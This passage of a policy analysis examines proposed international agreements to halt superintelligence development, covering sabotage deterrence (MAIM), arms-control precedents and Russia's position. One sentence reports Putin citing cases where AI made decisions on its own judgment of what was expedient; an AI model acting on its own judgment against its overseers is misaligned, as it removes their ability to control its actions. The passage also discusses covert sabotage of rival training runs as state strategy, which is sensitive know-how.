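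As that time shrinks, the two countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the agreement is no longer worth the cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Both periods fall well short of the five-year pause to which Gan applies the model. That pause would end in 2040 and is part of an AI Futures Project plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July.

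Gan's figures describe an illustrative scenario with assumed national payoffs, so the exact dates mean little. They also measure the time to reach the leader's frozen level rather than superintelligence. But the general result is plausible, and it makes a cap on chip production look more important than the MIRI draft suggests.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Some strategists expect governments to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether or not a treaty allows it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance through it. If each side expected this, both might avoid the most dangerous kinds of development. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction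 (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A government would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If the rival continued, the government could openly attack the data centre's computers, then bomb the site or its power supply, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) emphasises that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, relies on prevention rather than retaliation, so it can work even if the victim never learns who attacked.

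MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out what such a threat would need to succeed. Every path to superintelligence must cross a red line that rivals can monitor and everyone understands. The threatening state must be able and willing to attack, and the damage must outweigh what the target hopes to gain. The target must also care about costs and benefits.

The suggested red line is AI research that runs without people. MIRI objects that AI is taking over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act, and that the last stage could be too fast for a response. Without inspections, foreign governments would also struggle to tell when the line was being crossed. MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to secure those inspections, but the threat is weak until the inspections exist. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this uncertainty with nuclear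 deterrence, where the attack that triggers a response is unmistakable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give rivals months or years to act, and that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout, while METR struggled to measure the automation of research even with Anthropic's private data.

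Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Developers can restore a corrupted model from a saved copy, and MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged. The essay describes tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a government could also build underground or spread its training over many sites.

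Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, and that protecting them would take time and money. A state that protected its project anyway and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. However, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM requires projects to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage.

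The worst possibility is a war between nuclear powers. Researchers at the think tank RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, warn that a government might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that agreed steps and regular talks would reduce it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds that racing raises the risk of escalation, but predicts that deterrence by sabotage will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make projects harder to stop.

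*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to explain why fear of catastrophe alone may not restrain governments. In a nuclear standoff, waiting keeps the peace, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, so the prospect of a much worse one does not make governments more cautious. MAIM tries to change this by making attempts to win the race likely to fail.

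Delaney's estimates give MAIM about a 25% chance of working if the United States is ahead. This is the product of a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it would then do enough damage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would back down. The estimates are personal judgments, and he admits that they affect one another. A six-month delay would also be far too short if alignment research will take decades.

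American policy could instead discourage the attacks on which MAIM depends. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the lack of a clear strategy for deterring attacks on American AI as a significant gap. It recommends that Washington commit to responses such as sanctions if a foreign state steals model weights or sabotages AI infrastructure.

Two proposals from RAND researchers would rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would deter conflict by making AI systems and the industry around them more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience makes an attack less useful, but it would also make a project that broke an agreement harder to stop.

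MIRI would keep the threat but attach it to earlier, more visible steps, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. The draft agreement similarly sets limits that inspectors can check and backs them with the threat in Article XII. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections and enforceable agreements eventually, but they expect the threat of sabotage to push governments towards them. Setting limits first, as MIRI proposes, seems safer because governments would know them before anyone attacked.

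### What could persuade a nuclear-armed state

Threats will not bring every country into an agreement, so its founders would also have to offer something. The main options are:

| Offer | Why a government might want it | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Approved AI and chips | It could use modern AI without its own chip industry | Open models and smuggled chips provide some of the same benefits |
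| Shared benefits | It would receive medicines, computing time or money from permitted AI | Richer members could stop sharing |
| Security guarantees | It would have less reason to fear an AI-enabled attack | Nobody could easily enforce a promise made by a superpower |
| Sanctions relief | It could trade and borrow more freely | A later government could restore the sanctions |

Access to AI would probably persuade most countries without nuclear weapons to join. Under the MIRI draft, only members could own large clusters, and members would restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. That gives any country that has to import its chips a strong incentive to join. Access to AI should also appeal to India and Pakistan, but much less to North Korea, which has already accepted extreme isolation to keep its nuclear weapons.

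Sanctions relief would matter more to Russia and North Korea. Other governments could grant it in stages and withdraw it after a violation. But they imposed many of those sanctions over the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear programme, and would be reluctant to lift them in return for limits on AI. Russia and North Korea may also doubt that the relief would last, because Iran accepted nuclear limits in exchange for relief in 2015, and the United States left that deal and restored its sanctions in 2018.

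Security is likely to matter most to a nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments may fear the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and might be tempted to start a war to prevent this. Delaney doubts that any promise could bind the United States once it had overwhelming power. A verified halt is more convincing than a promise because it keeps every member from getting that power. A country that joined would therefore protect its nuclear deterrent without trusting American intentions.

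A nuclear power without a council seat would still need to trust the inspections' findings. The MIRI draft would let the council invite selected members to its discussions and give them sensitive information. A permanent right to see the evidence might be worth more to such a country than money or approved AI, because it could then judge for itself whether the United States and China were complying.

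If a nuclear-armed state still refused, the best response would depend on how many chips it had. Export controls could keep a country with few chips far from superintelligence without force, provided smuggling stayed small and algorithms did not improve too much. They would come too late to work against a country that already had millions of chips. The other members would have to offer that country terms it preferred to racing, or accept a serious risk of war to stop it.

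## What earlier arms agreements show

Governments have tried most of these measures before, in agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Some of those agreements worked for decades, but the Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet Union from running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, looked for a way to prevent an arms race and decided that inspections would not be enough. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant and spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would gain an advantage if the system collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control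 of Powerful Technology*).

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose partly to please Congress, presented a harsher version to a UN commission in June. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and the Security Council veto would no longer apply to atomic matters. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources and end with the United States giving up its bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months, keep the veto, and each punish their own violators. In December, ten of the commission's 12 members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

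The two sides argued mostly about inspections and the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even if they had settled those disputes. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials expected the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

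Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless in practice, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. By the same reasoning, the American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft would matter less for sanctions than for inspections, which a veto can block.

A more useful lesson is that the order of concessions matters. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that the Baruch Plan asked it to give up both at the outset. China could object to a register of AI chips on similar grounds. Analysts already know roughly how many chips American companies own but are much less sure how many have been smuggled into China, so a register would initially reveal more about China than about the United States.

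The plan also relied on uranium being rare. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) points out that by the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it, so controlling the mines would no longer work. Controls on AI chips would fail in much the same way if better algorithms made large numbers of chips unnecessary.

In 1946, any inspection thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have exposed Soviet military secrets. That problem may now be easier to solve. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that would show inspectors only whether a rule had been broken. Nobody could have built such a data centre in 1946.

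### Bans that came before deployment

Three later agreements banned weapons before armies had deployed them widely. The United States, China and Russia belong to all three.

| Agreement | Parties | What it bans | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | More than 110 states | Nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon | Visits to bases on the Moon, but no inspection of satellites | No known nuclear weapon in orbit |
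| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | More than 90 states | Nuclear weapons on the seabed more than 12 nautical miles from the coast | Observation at sea, then consultation and agreed inspections | No known violation |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | More than 100 states | Laser weapons designed to blind people permanently | None | No known widespread use |

Governments gave up little by signing these agreements. A warhead in orbit is expensive, hard to maintain and over its target only at certain times, while a missile in a silo is always ready. Launchers fixed to the seabed would be easier to find than submarines, which the Seabed Treaty does not restrict. Armies that gave up blinding lasers could still shoot enemy soldiers and use other lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

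The ban on blinding laser weapons probably did keep some weapons out of use. In 1995 a Chinese company was already marketing one, and the US Army cancelled a similar weapon shortly before diplomats adopted the ban.

When a banned weapon looked useful, governments came as close to it as the rules allowed. From 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a missile whose warhead would enter orbit but come down before completing a circuit, and American officials accepted that this did not break the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban.

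Low military value therefore seems to explain most of the success of these bans. They are a poor precedent for superintelligence if governments expect it to bring lasting dominance, but a better one if governments believe that nobody could control it, because a weapon its owner cannot control also has little military value. The precedent will persuade only those who already accept that superintelligence could not be controlled.

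### Treaties between rivals

Other agreements covered weapons that governments valued highly or had already built in large numbers:

| Agreement | Time to negotiate | Parties | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | About 3 years from the first American draft | 191 states | International inspections in states without nuclear weapons | Probably fewer nuclear powers; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left |
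| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | About 7 years | United States and Soviet Union, later its successor states | Satellites, inspections and monitors at missile factories | The parties destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 9 years | United States and Soviet Union, later its successor states | Satellites, inspections and shared data from missile tests | The parties completed their cuts in 2001; the treaty expired in 2009 |
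| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | About 12 years | 193 states | Declarations, and inspections of stockpiles and factories | The parties destroyed their declared stockpiles by 2023; some chemical attacks continued |
| New START, 2010 | About 1 year | United States and Russia | Satellites, inspections and data exchanges | Both sides largely kept to the limits; the treaty expired in 2026 |

The INF Treaty is the best evidence that bitter rivals can accept inspectors. In 1979 NATO responded to new Soviet missiles by offering talks while preparing to station 572 American missiles in Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived, and returned in March 1985, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power that month, later agreed to intrusive inspections.

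Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to NATO (2019). This gives some support to Goldstein and Salib, who want Washington to bargain for a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's AI. But the threat against the Soviet Union had produced no agreement before the Soviet leadership changed.

Under the INF Treaty, each side could at first make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, the same number as the MIRI draft allows. But INF inspectors went to sites that both governments had listed, so their success does not show that inspectors could find a hidden data centre.

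The treaty's end shows the danger of loopholes. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* reports how, according to American intelligence, Russia developed it. Russia could legally test the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft, and over a short distance from a mobile launcher. It combined the two kinds of test to develop a long-range mobile missile that the treaty prohibited. An AI developer could similarly split a forbidden training job into several permitted runs.

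Russia denied violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and accused the United States of putting launchers in Europe that could fire cruise missiles. Inspectors could not settle the dispute because their right to visit sites had lapsed in 2001. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and President Trump gave Chinese missiles, which the treaty had never covered, as another reason for leaving.

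START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Negotiations began in 1982, and the two sides completed the cuts almost 20 years later. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers the treaty too complicated and expensive. It also finds that the numerical limits soon became outdated, while the inspections and exchanges of information stayed valuable to the end. The same may well be true of an AI agreement, since officials who already have access to data centres can apply a new compute limit much faster than officials who must first negotiate access.

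New START took only about a year to negotiate, partly because the United States and Russia had long experience with its predecessor. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

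New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. The United States wanted a new treaty that would count all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks and said that the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals, should make cuts first.

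By December no negotiations had started. The three presidents promised in Shenzhen to hold talks on nuclear risks, but Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that these countries, with Britain and France, have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. An AI agreement would therefore need cooperation among three governments with no binding limits on their strategic nuclear weapons. It would also reverse their usual positions, because the United States is ahead in AI and China could demand that it stop first.

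### Treaties open to every country

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament. Analysts generally credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear powers, though nobody can know how many there would have been without it.

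Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) missed much of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspecting the sites Iraq had declared. The agency learned the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991, and then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

Sharing civilian technology also had risks. Summerscales counts India and Pakistan among the countries that built bombs after receiving peaceful nuclear assistance under a 1950s American programme. A country that joined an AI agreement to obtain chips could likewise use them for forbidden training, unless inspectors kept monitoring the chips.

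The NPT has remained in force even though four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside it. The treaty text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats a single superintelligence built by a non-member as comparably dangerous to a mass nuclear exchange. If that is right, an agreement that prevented superintelligence only as well as the NPT has prevented the spread of nuclear weapons would fail.

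The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model for dealing with private companies. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, so the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon and lets inspectors visit ordinary factories. The American chemical industry helped work out the inspection rules and supported ratification. Companies accepted the visits partly because the rules protected their trade secrets and the convention restricts trade with countries that have not joined.

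By July 2023 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. In the convention's first 25 years no government requested a challenge inspection, although the rules make one hard to block. Governments may have feared that inspectors would find nothing, or that the accused country would request an inspection in return. For the same reasons, governments might not use a right to inspect suspicious data centres.

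### The convention without inspections

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a treaty that would ban research and provide for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto. The convention now has 190 parties, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict.

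Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some of the programme's factories could start making thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents for use as weapons.

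American restraint did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop developing biological weapons. Part of the reason, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), is that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists who wanted to work on genetic engineering won support by stressing its military uses. AI researchers in a country that was behind could make the same argument to their generals.

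American deception could have encouraged Soviet cheating. Until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this did not influence the Soviet decision to cheat. In an assurance game, though, a false report that a rival is racing could start a race.

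The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret for a long time. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got an insider's account only in October 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister on as many as 15 occasions to close the programme. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Soviet documents show that he knew about it. President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and agreed to visits, but talks on them had collapsed by 1996. Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

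This weakens the case for plans that depend on whistleblowers. If each employee had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, as in the earlier example of an AI team, a programme with tens of thousands of workers would almost certainly have been exposed. Yet more than 14 years passed before a senior defector came forward. Many employees did not know the programme's overall purpose, and anyone who talked risked severe punishment. A secret AI project in a closed state could use the same methods with far fewer people.

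Inspections might not have exposed every violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Negotiators later drafted a protocol for checking compliance, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not improve compliance and could harm national security and commercial interests, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. AI companies could make the same objections to inspectors in their data centres. Talks on strengthening the convention were still under way in Geneva in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

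Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the MIRI draft includes both a research ban and on-site inspections. Its weak point is that a few people in an ordinary building can do forbidden research, which is also true of research on biological weapons.

### What carries over to AI

AI chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium was. Many countries can mine uranium, but only a few companies can make advanced chips, and large data centres are as conspicuous as nuclear plants. An uncontrolled superintelligence would also endanger every country, including the one that built it. Fear of a shared danger helped bring about nuclear agreements, but governments negotiated them after seeing the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has caused no comparable disaster.

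The differences are large:

- **Civilian value.** Banning a class of missiles took no useful product away from the public. More than a billion people use AI, and companies and investors expect large profits from better models.
- **Copying.** Destroying a missile leaves one fewer. Deleting a model achieves nothing if somebody has kept a copy, and a model with 100 billion weights fits on a memory card.
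- **Private developers.** Governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, while companies lead in AI and could lobby against limits or move abroad.
- **Speed.** START I took nine years to negotiate. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time.

No single treaty is a good model for an entire AI agreement. Nuclear safeguards are a useful model for monitoring chips, which inspectors can count, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is one for monitoring private companies. Model weights resemble germs, because one stolen copy, like a small sample of a germ, can be used to replace everything that inspectors destroyed.

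Some scholars think the nuclear comparison is more misleading than helpful. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is an enabling technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon. In 2023 Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, rejected calls to govern AI on the nuclear model. On this view, an "IAEA for AI" would have no well-defined material to guard, because hospitals, banks and armies use the same chips and methods.

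Proponents of a halt can answer that they want to restrict very large training runs, which are much easier to define than AI in general. That is a good answer for restrictions on chips, but it does not cover the ban on research, where the line between permitted and forbidden work would be far less clear.

Others find the comparison useful. Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos National Laboratory quoted by Summerscales, asks whether the world is "in September 1945, for AI". Greminger of GCSP points out that rivals have also cooperated to protect the ozone layer and, in the past two years, agreed on a UN convention against cybercrime. Those are easier cases because manufacturers found substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, and the cybercrime convention did not ask any country to give up a technology in which it was ahead.

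Zaidi and Dafoe use the nuclear case but list many ways in which it is a poor guide to AI. A few of these differences favour an AI agreement, since the great powers know more about each other than they did in 1946 and, in their judgment, have less directly opposed interests. The most serious difference makes an agreement harder. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from additional warheads, so it can accept a cap, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops adding to a country's power. If there is none, a government under a cap on AI would always have something to gain by exceeding it, unless it feared the result more than it wanted the advantage.

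## Who takes part: Russia, other states and the United Nations

Two governments can agree faster than twenty, but every country they leave out is somewhere a developer could go to escape the rules. The main choices of membership are:

| Members | Speed | Coverage | Legitimacy | Danger from a holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | A year or two, once both want a deal | About 82% of AI compute | Weak, because two governments decide for everyone | Small at first, but it grows as training gets cheaper |
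| United States, China and Russia | Slower, with a third government able to block decisions | Hardly any more compute, but the three largest nuclear arsenals | Little better | One fewer place for evaders to go |
| Perhaps 10 to 20 AI and chip-making states | Several years | Nearly all advanced chip production and most data centres | Better, though most poor countries have no say | Small while outsiders depend on imported chips |
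| A UN treaty | Possibly a decade or more | Every country that ratifies | Strongest | A country that refuses may also be able to block the text |

The speeds are guesses based on arms treaties. New START took about a year to negotiate, and the Chemical Weapons Convention about 12.

Consensus rules cause part of the delay. If each member had an independent 1% chance of blocking a decision, two members would block 2% of decisions and 20 would block 18%. A group of 128, the number of countries in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, would block 72%. Real governments are not equally likely to object, so adding a country with no strong interest in the matter would cause less delay than in this example. A large group could decide by majority vote instead, but the United States and China would probably not agree to be outvoted.

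### Chips outside the United States and China

The 18% of AI compute outside the United States and China comes to about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. If its owners could pool it, they could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in about three months, but the chips are spread over many countries. American companies own a good part of them, and an American law could restrict those chips wherever they are. A deal between the United States and China would therefore cover most existing chips, but new ones could still go to buyers elsewhere unless the countries that make them also joined.

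A wider group would need to include the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which supply chipmaking machines, finished chips, memory and materials. Inspectors would need to visit TSMC, but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not sign a treaty alongside it. AI inspectors could instead work at TSMC on terms like those for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. The International Atomic Energy Agency has checked Taiwan's reactors for decades under a 1971 arrangement that includes the United States, although China belongs to the agency and Taiwan does not.

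### What Putin and his diplomats want

On 1 October, President Putin called for international rules on AI at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual foreign policy forum. The state broadcaster RT quotes him as saying it would be very good to work out rules in good time, "in the interests of all humanity". The news site Life.ru reports that in the same speech he described the limits on using AI in security as a matter of human survival.

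That second remark was about war. Putin said that AI makes weapons more effective and conflicts more destructive, and he asked for an honest international discussion among professionals about where modern warfare was heading and how to keep it within humanitarian bounds. He came closer to discussing the loss of control over AI when he mentioned civilian and military cases in which AI had already made decisions based on its own judgment of what was expedient. But he also said, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, that nobody can stop technical progress. He wanted countries to understand its consequences and to protect their sovereignty without falling behind.

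Three days later the business daily Kommersant reported that Russia was not ready for serious limits on its military AI. This is hard to reconcile with talk of human survival, but it need not prevent Russia from accepting a limit on training, because much battlefield AI is small. Training ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition model from 2015, took roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a 3,000th of the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. Russia could keep improving drones that recognise tanks and still obey the draft's ceiling. It would find inspections of military data centres much harder to accept.

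At the three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Putin said Russia was ready to work with China and the United States on AI governance (Xiong, 2026, *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump*, Xinhua). Afterwards he told reporters that all three leaders had broadly agreed to pay attention to certain uses of AI, so that no security threats would arise (RT). He did not say which uses, and the leaders' joint declaration does not mention AI.

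RT also reported his claim that Russia has a global advantage in AI, but did not explain what the advantage is. The compute figures don't support one at the frontier. A week later, Putin described the rising cost of the most advanced models as a barrier that would take huge new investment to overcome. A country that cannot afford to train such models gives up little by accepting a limit on them.

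Putin made that remark on 26 November at AI Journey, a conference run by the Russian bank Sber. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports most of what he said. He noted a serious rise in AI incidents around the world and expected AI to become a more powerful weapon, but he opposed "excessive prohibitions" and thought attempts to block the technology could not succeed. He also insisted that Russia must set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its own foundation models. RT used this last point as its headline.

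Russia could keep this kind of national control under shared principles that each government applies for itself, but not under the MIRI draft, in which a Russian training run would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Putin also warned that Russia must never be in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working, so he would presumably reject the kill switches and expiring chip licences that Scher and colleagues considered.

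Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov has focused on who controls the technology. In July he said that AI should serve all countries, and not "a narrow circle of states and corporations" (Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026)). In October he criticised the American label "super intelligence" (SI) as a departure from a human-centred approach, which he said requires people to keep control over significant decisions. He told Sputnik that the wider American strategy was concentrating technology in a few hands, making unilateral sanctions routine and widening the digital divide.

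Alimov's complaint can be used to argue both for and against an agreement. A halt is meant to keep people in control, and it would also stop the United States from gaining the dominance he objects to. But a council of two governments that licensed everyone else's AI would leave control with a very narrow circle of countries.

### Russia in the autonomous weapons talks

Russia praised the UN's Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in September but delayed them in November. Governments have discussed these weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

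Alexander Repkin, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council on 23 September that military AI should be discussed in the Geneva talks. A group of government experts there had just agreed on a report with a working definition of autonomous weapons and ways to keep them under human control. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, he suggested restricting the types of target, limiting where and how long a weapon operates, and ensuring that people can intervene and switch it off. Each government would choose which forms of control to use. Repkin said that undermining the work in Geneva would be a mistake, and that any dialogue on AI should proceed by consensus.

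Two months later the convention's members met to decide what to do next. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites reports from Politico and NPR that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations negotiated informally to get around the block.

Countries at UN talks agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and government experts are due to report in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiating rules immediately, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

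Campaigners blamed Russia most, but the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that most countries favoured binding rules. Russia could have blocked the final decision but accepted it.

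The talks are good evidence of how Russia might use a veto, but weaker evidence of what it would do about superintelligence. Russia can build autonomous weapons and has a use for them in Ukraine, while it is far from building a superintelligence. A government may well oppose a ban on a weapon it has but accept a ban on one that only its rivals could make, though it would still want to know that they were complying.

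### Reasons to bring Russia in

The most important reason to include Russia is its nuclear deterrent, which relies on submarines and mobile launchers that an enemy cannot easily find. If Russian leaders believed that an American AI could soon locate them all, they might threaten or attack the data centres involved. They would have less reason to fear this if they could see the inspection results themselves.

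Russia could also shelter people who wanted to evade the rules. Western governments have long accused it of tolerating ransomware gangs that leave Russian targets alone. Russia has cheap energy, plenty of room for data centres and many good mathematicians. Restricted research needs few chips, and the MIRI draft's research ban would not apply in Russia if it had not joined, so an American or Chinese researcher whose project became illegal at home could continue it there.

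How much this matters depends on how long the agreement has to last. A Russian site with 10,000 H100s would need about 79 years to perform 10²⁸ FLOP. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, then after about two and a half years the site would need only one year to get the same result. The two leading powers could therefore probably manage a short pause without Russia, but for a halt lasting decades they would need either its cooperation or very tight control of its chips.

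Another reason to include Russia is its veto on the Security Council. Russian consent would help mainly against a smaller country that refused to cooperate, because the United States and China could veto action against themselves.

### Reasons to start without Russia

If Russia joined the Executive Council on the same terms as the United States and China, any of the three could block an inspection or a lower training ceiling. Russia could then demand concessions on Ukraine or on sanctions in return for its vote to inspect a data centre in Texas. It would lose little by delaying, since it has few chips of its own.

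Russia's record on arms control, from the Soviet biological weapons programme to the INF Treaty, also counts against it. The United States has abandoned agreements too, including the Iran nuclear deal. But American companies would be especially reluctant to open their data centres to Russian inspectors during a war in which the United States has helped Ukraine, since AI secrets could have military value within weeks.

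China may be able to restrain Russia whether or not Russia signs an agreement, because Russia gets around export controls mainly through China. If China joined and enforced the agreement, Russia would lose much of its access to AI chips. But China would have to police trade with a close partner to uphold a treaty with the United States, and it would want something in return. A few thousand chips could still be smuggled across the border between China and Russia, which is more than 4,000 kilometres long.

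Russia would benefit from an American and Chinese halt even if it promised nothing itself, because its deterrent would be safer. That gives it less reason to join, but also less reason to sabotage the halt. It might be content to stay outside, complain about the great powers' monopoly and keep its military AI free of inspection.

### Ukraine and the price of a bargain

Inducements such as access to approved AI chips might persuade other countries to join, but they are hard to offer Russia while the war in Ukraine continues. Western governments restrict chip sales to Russia because its armed forces could use them. A monitored data centre might reduce that risk if inspectors could confirm that only civilians used its chips. Inspectors would still have to stop the operator from designing drones there, and the MIRI draft's checks are meant to detect forbidden training and research, not ordinary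 military use.

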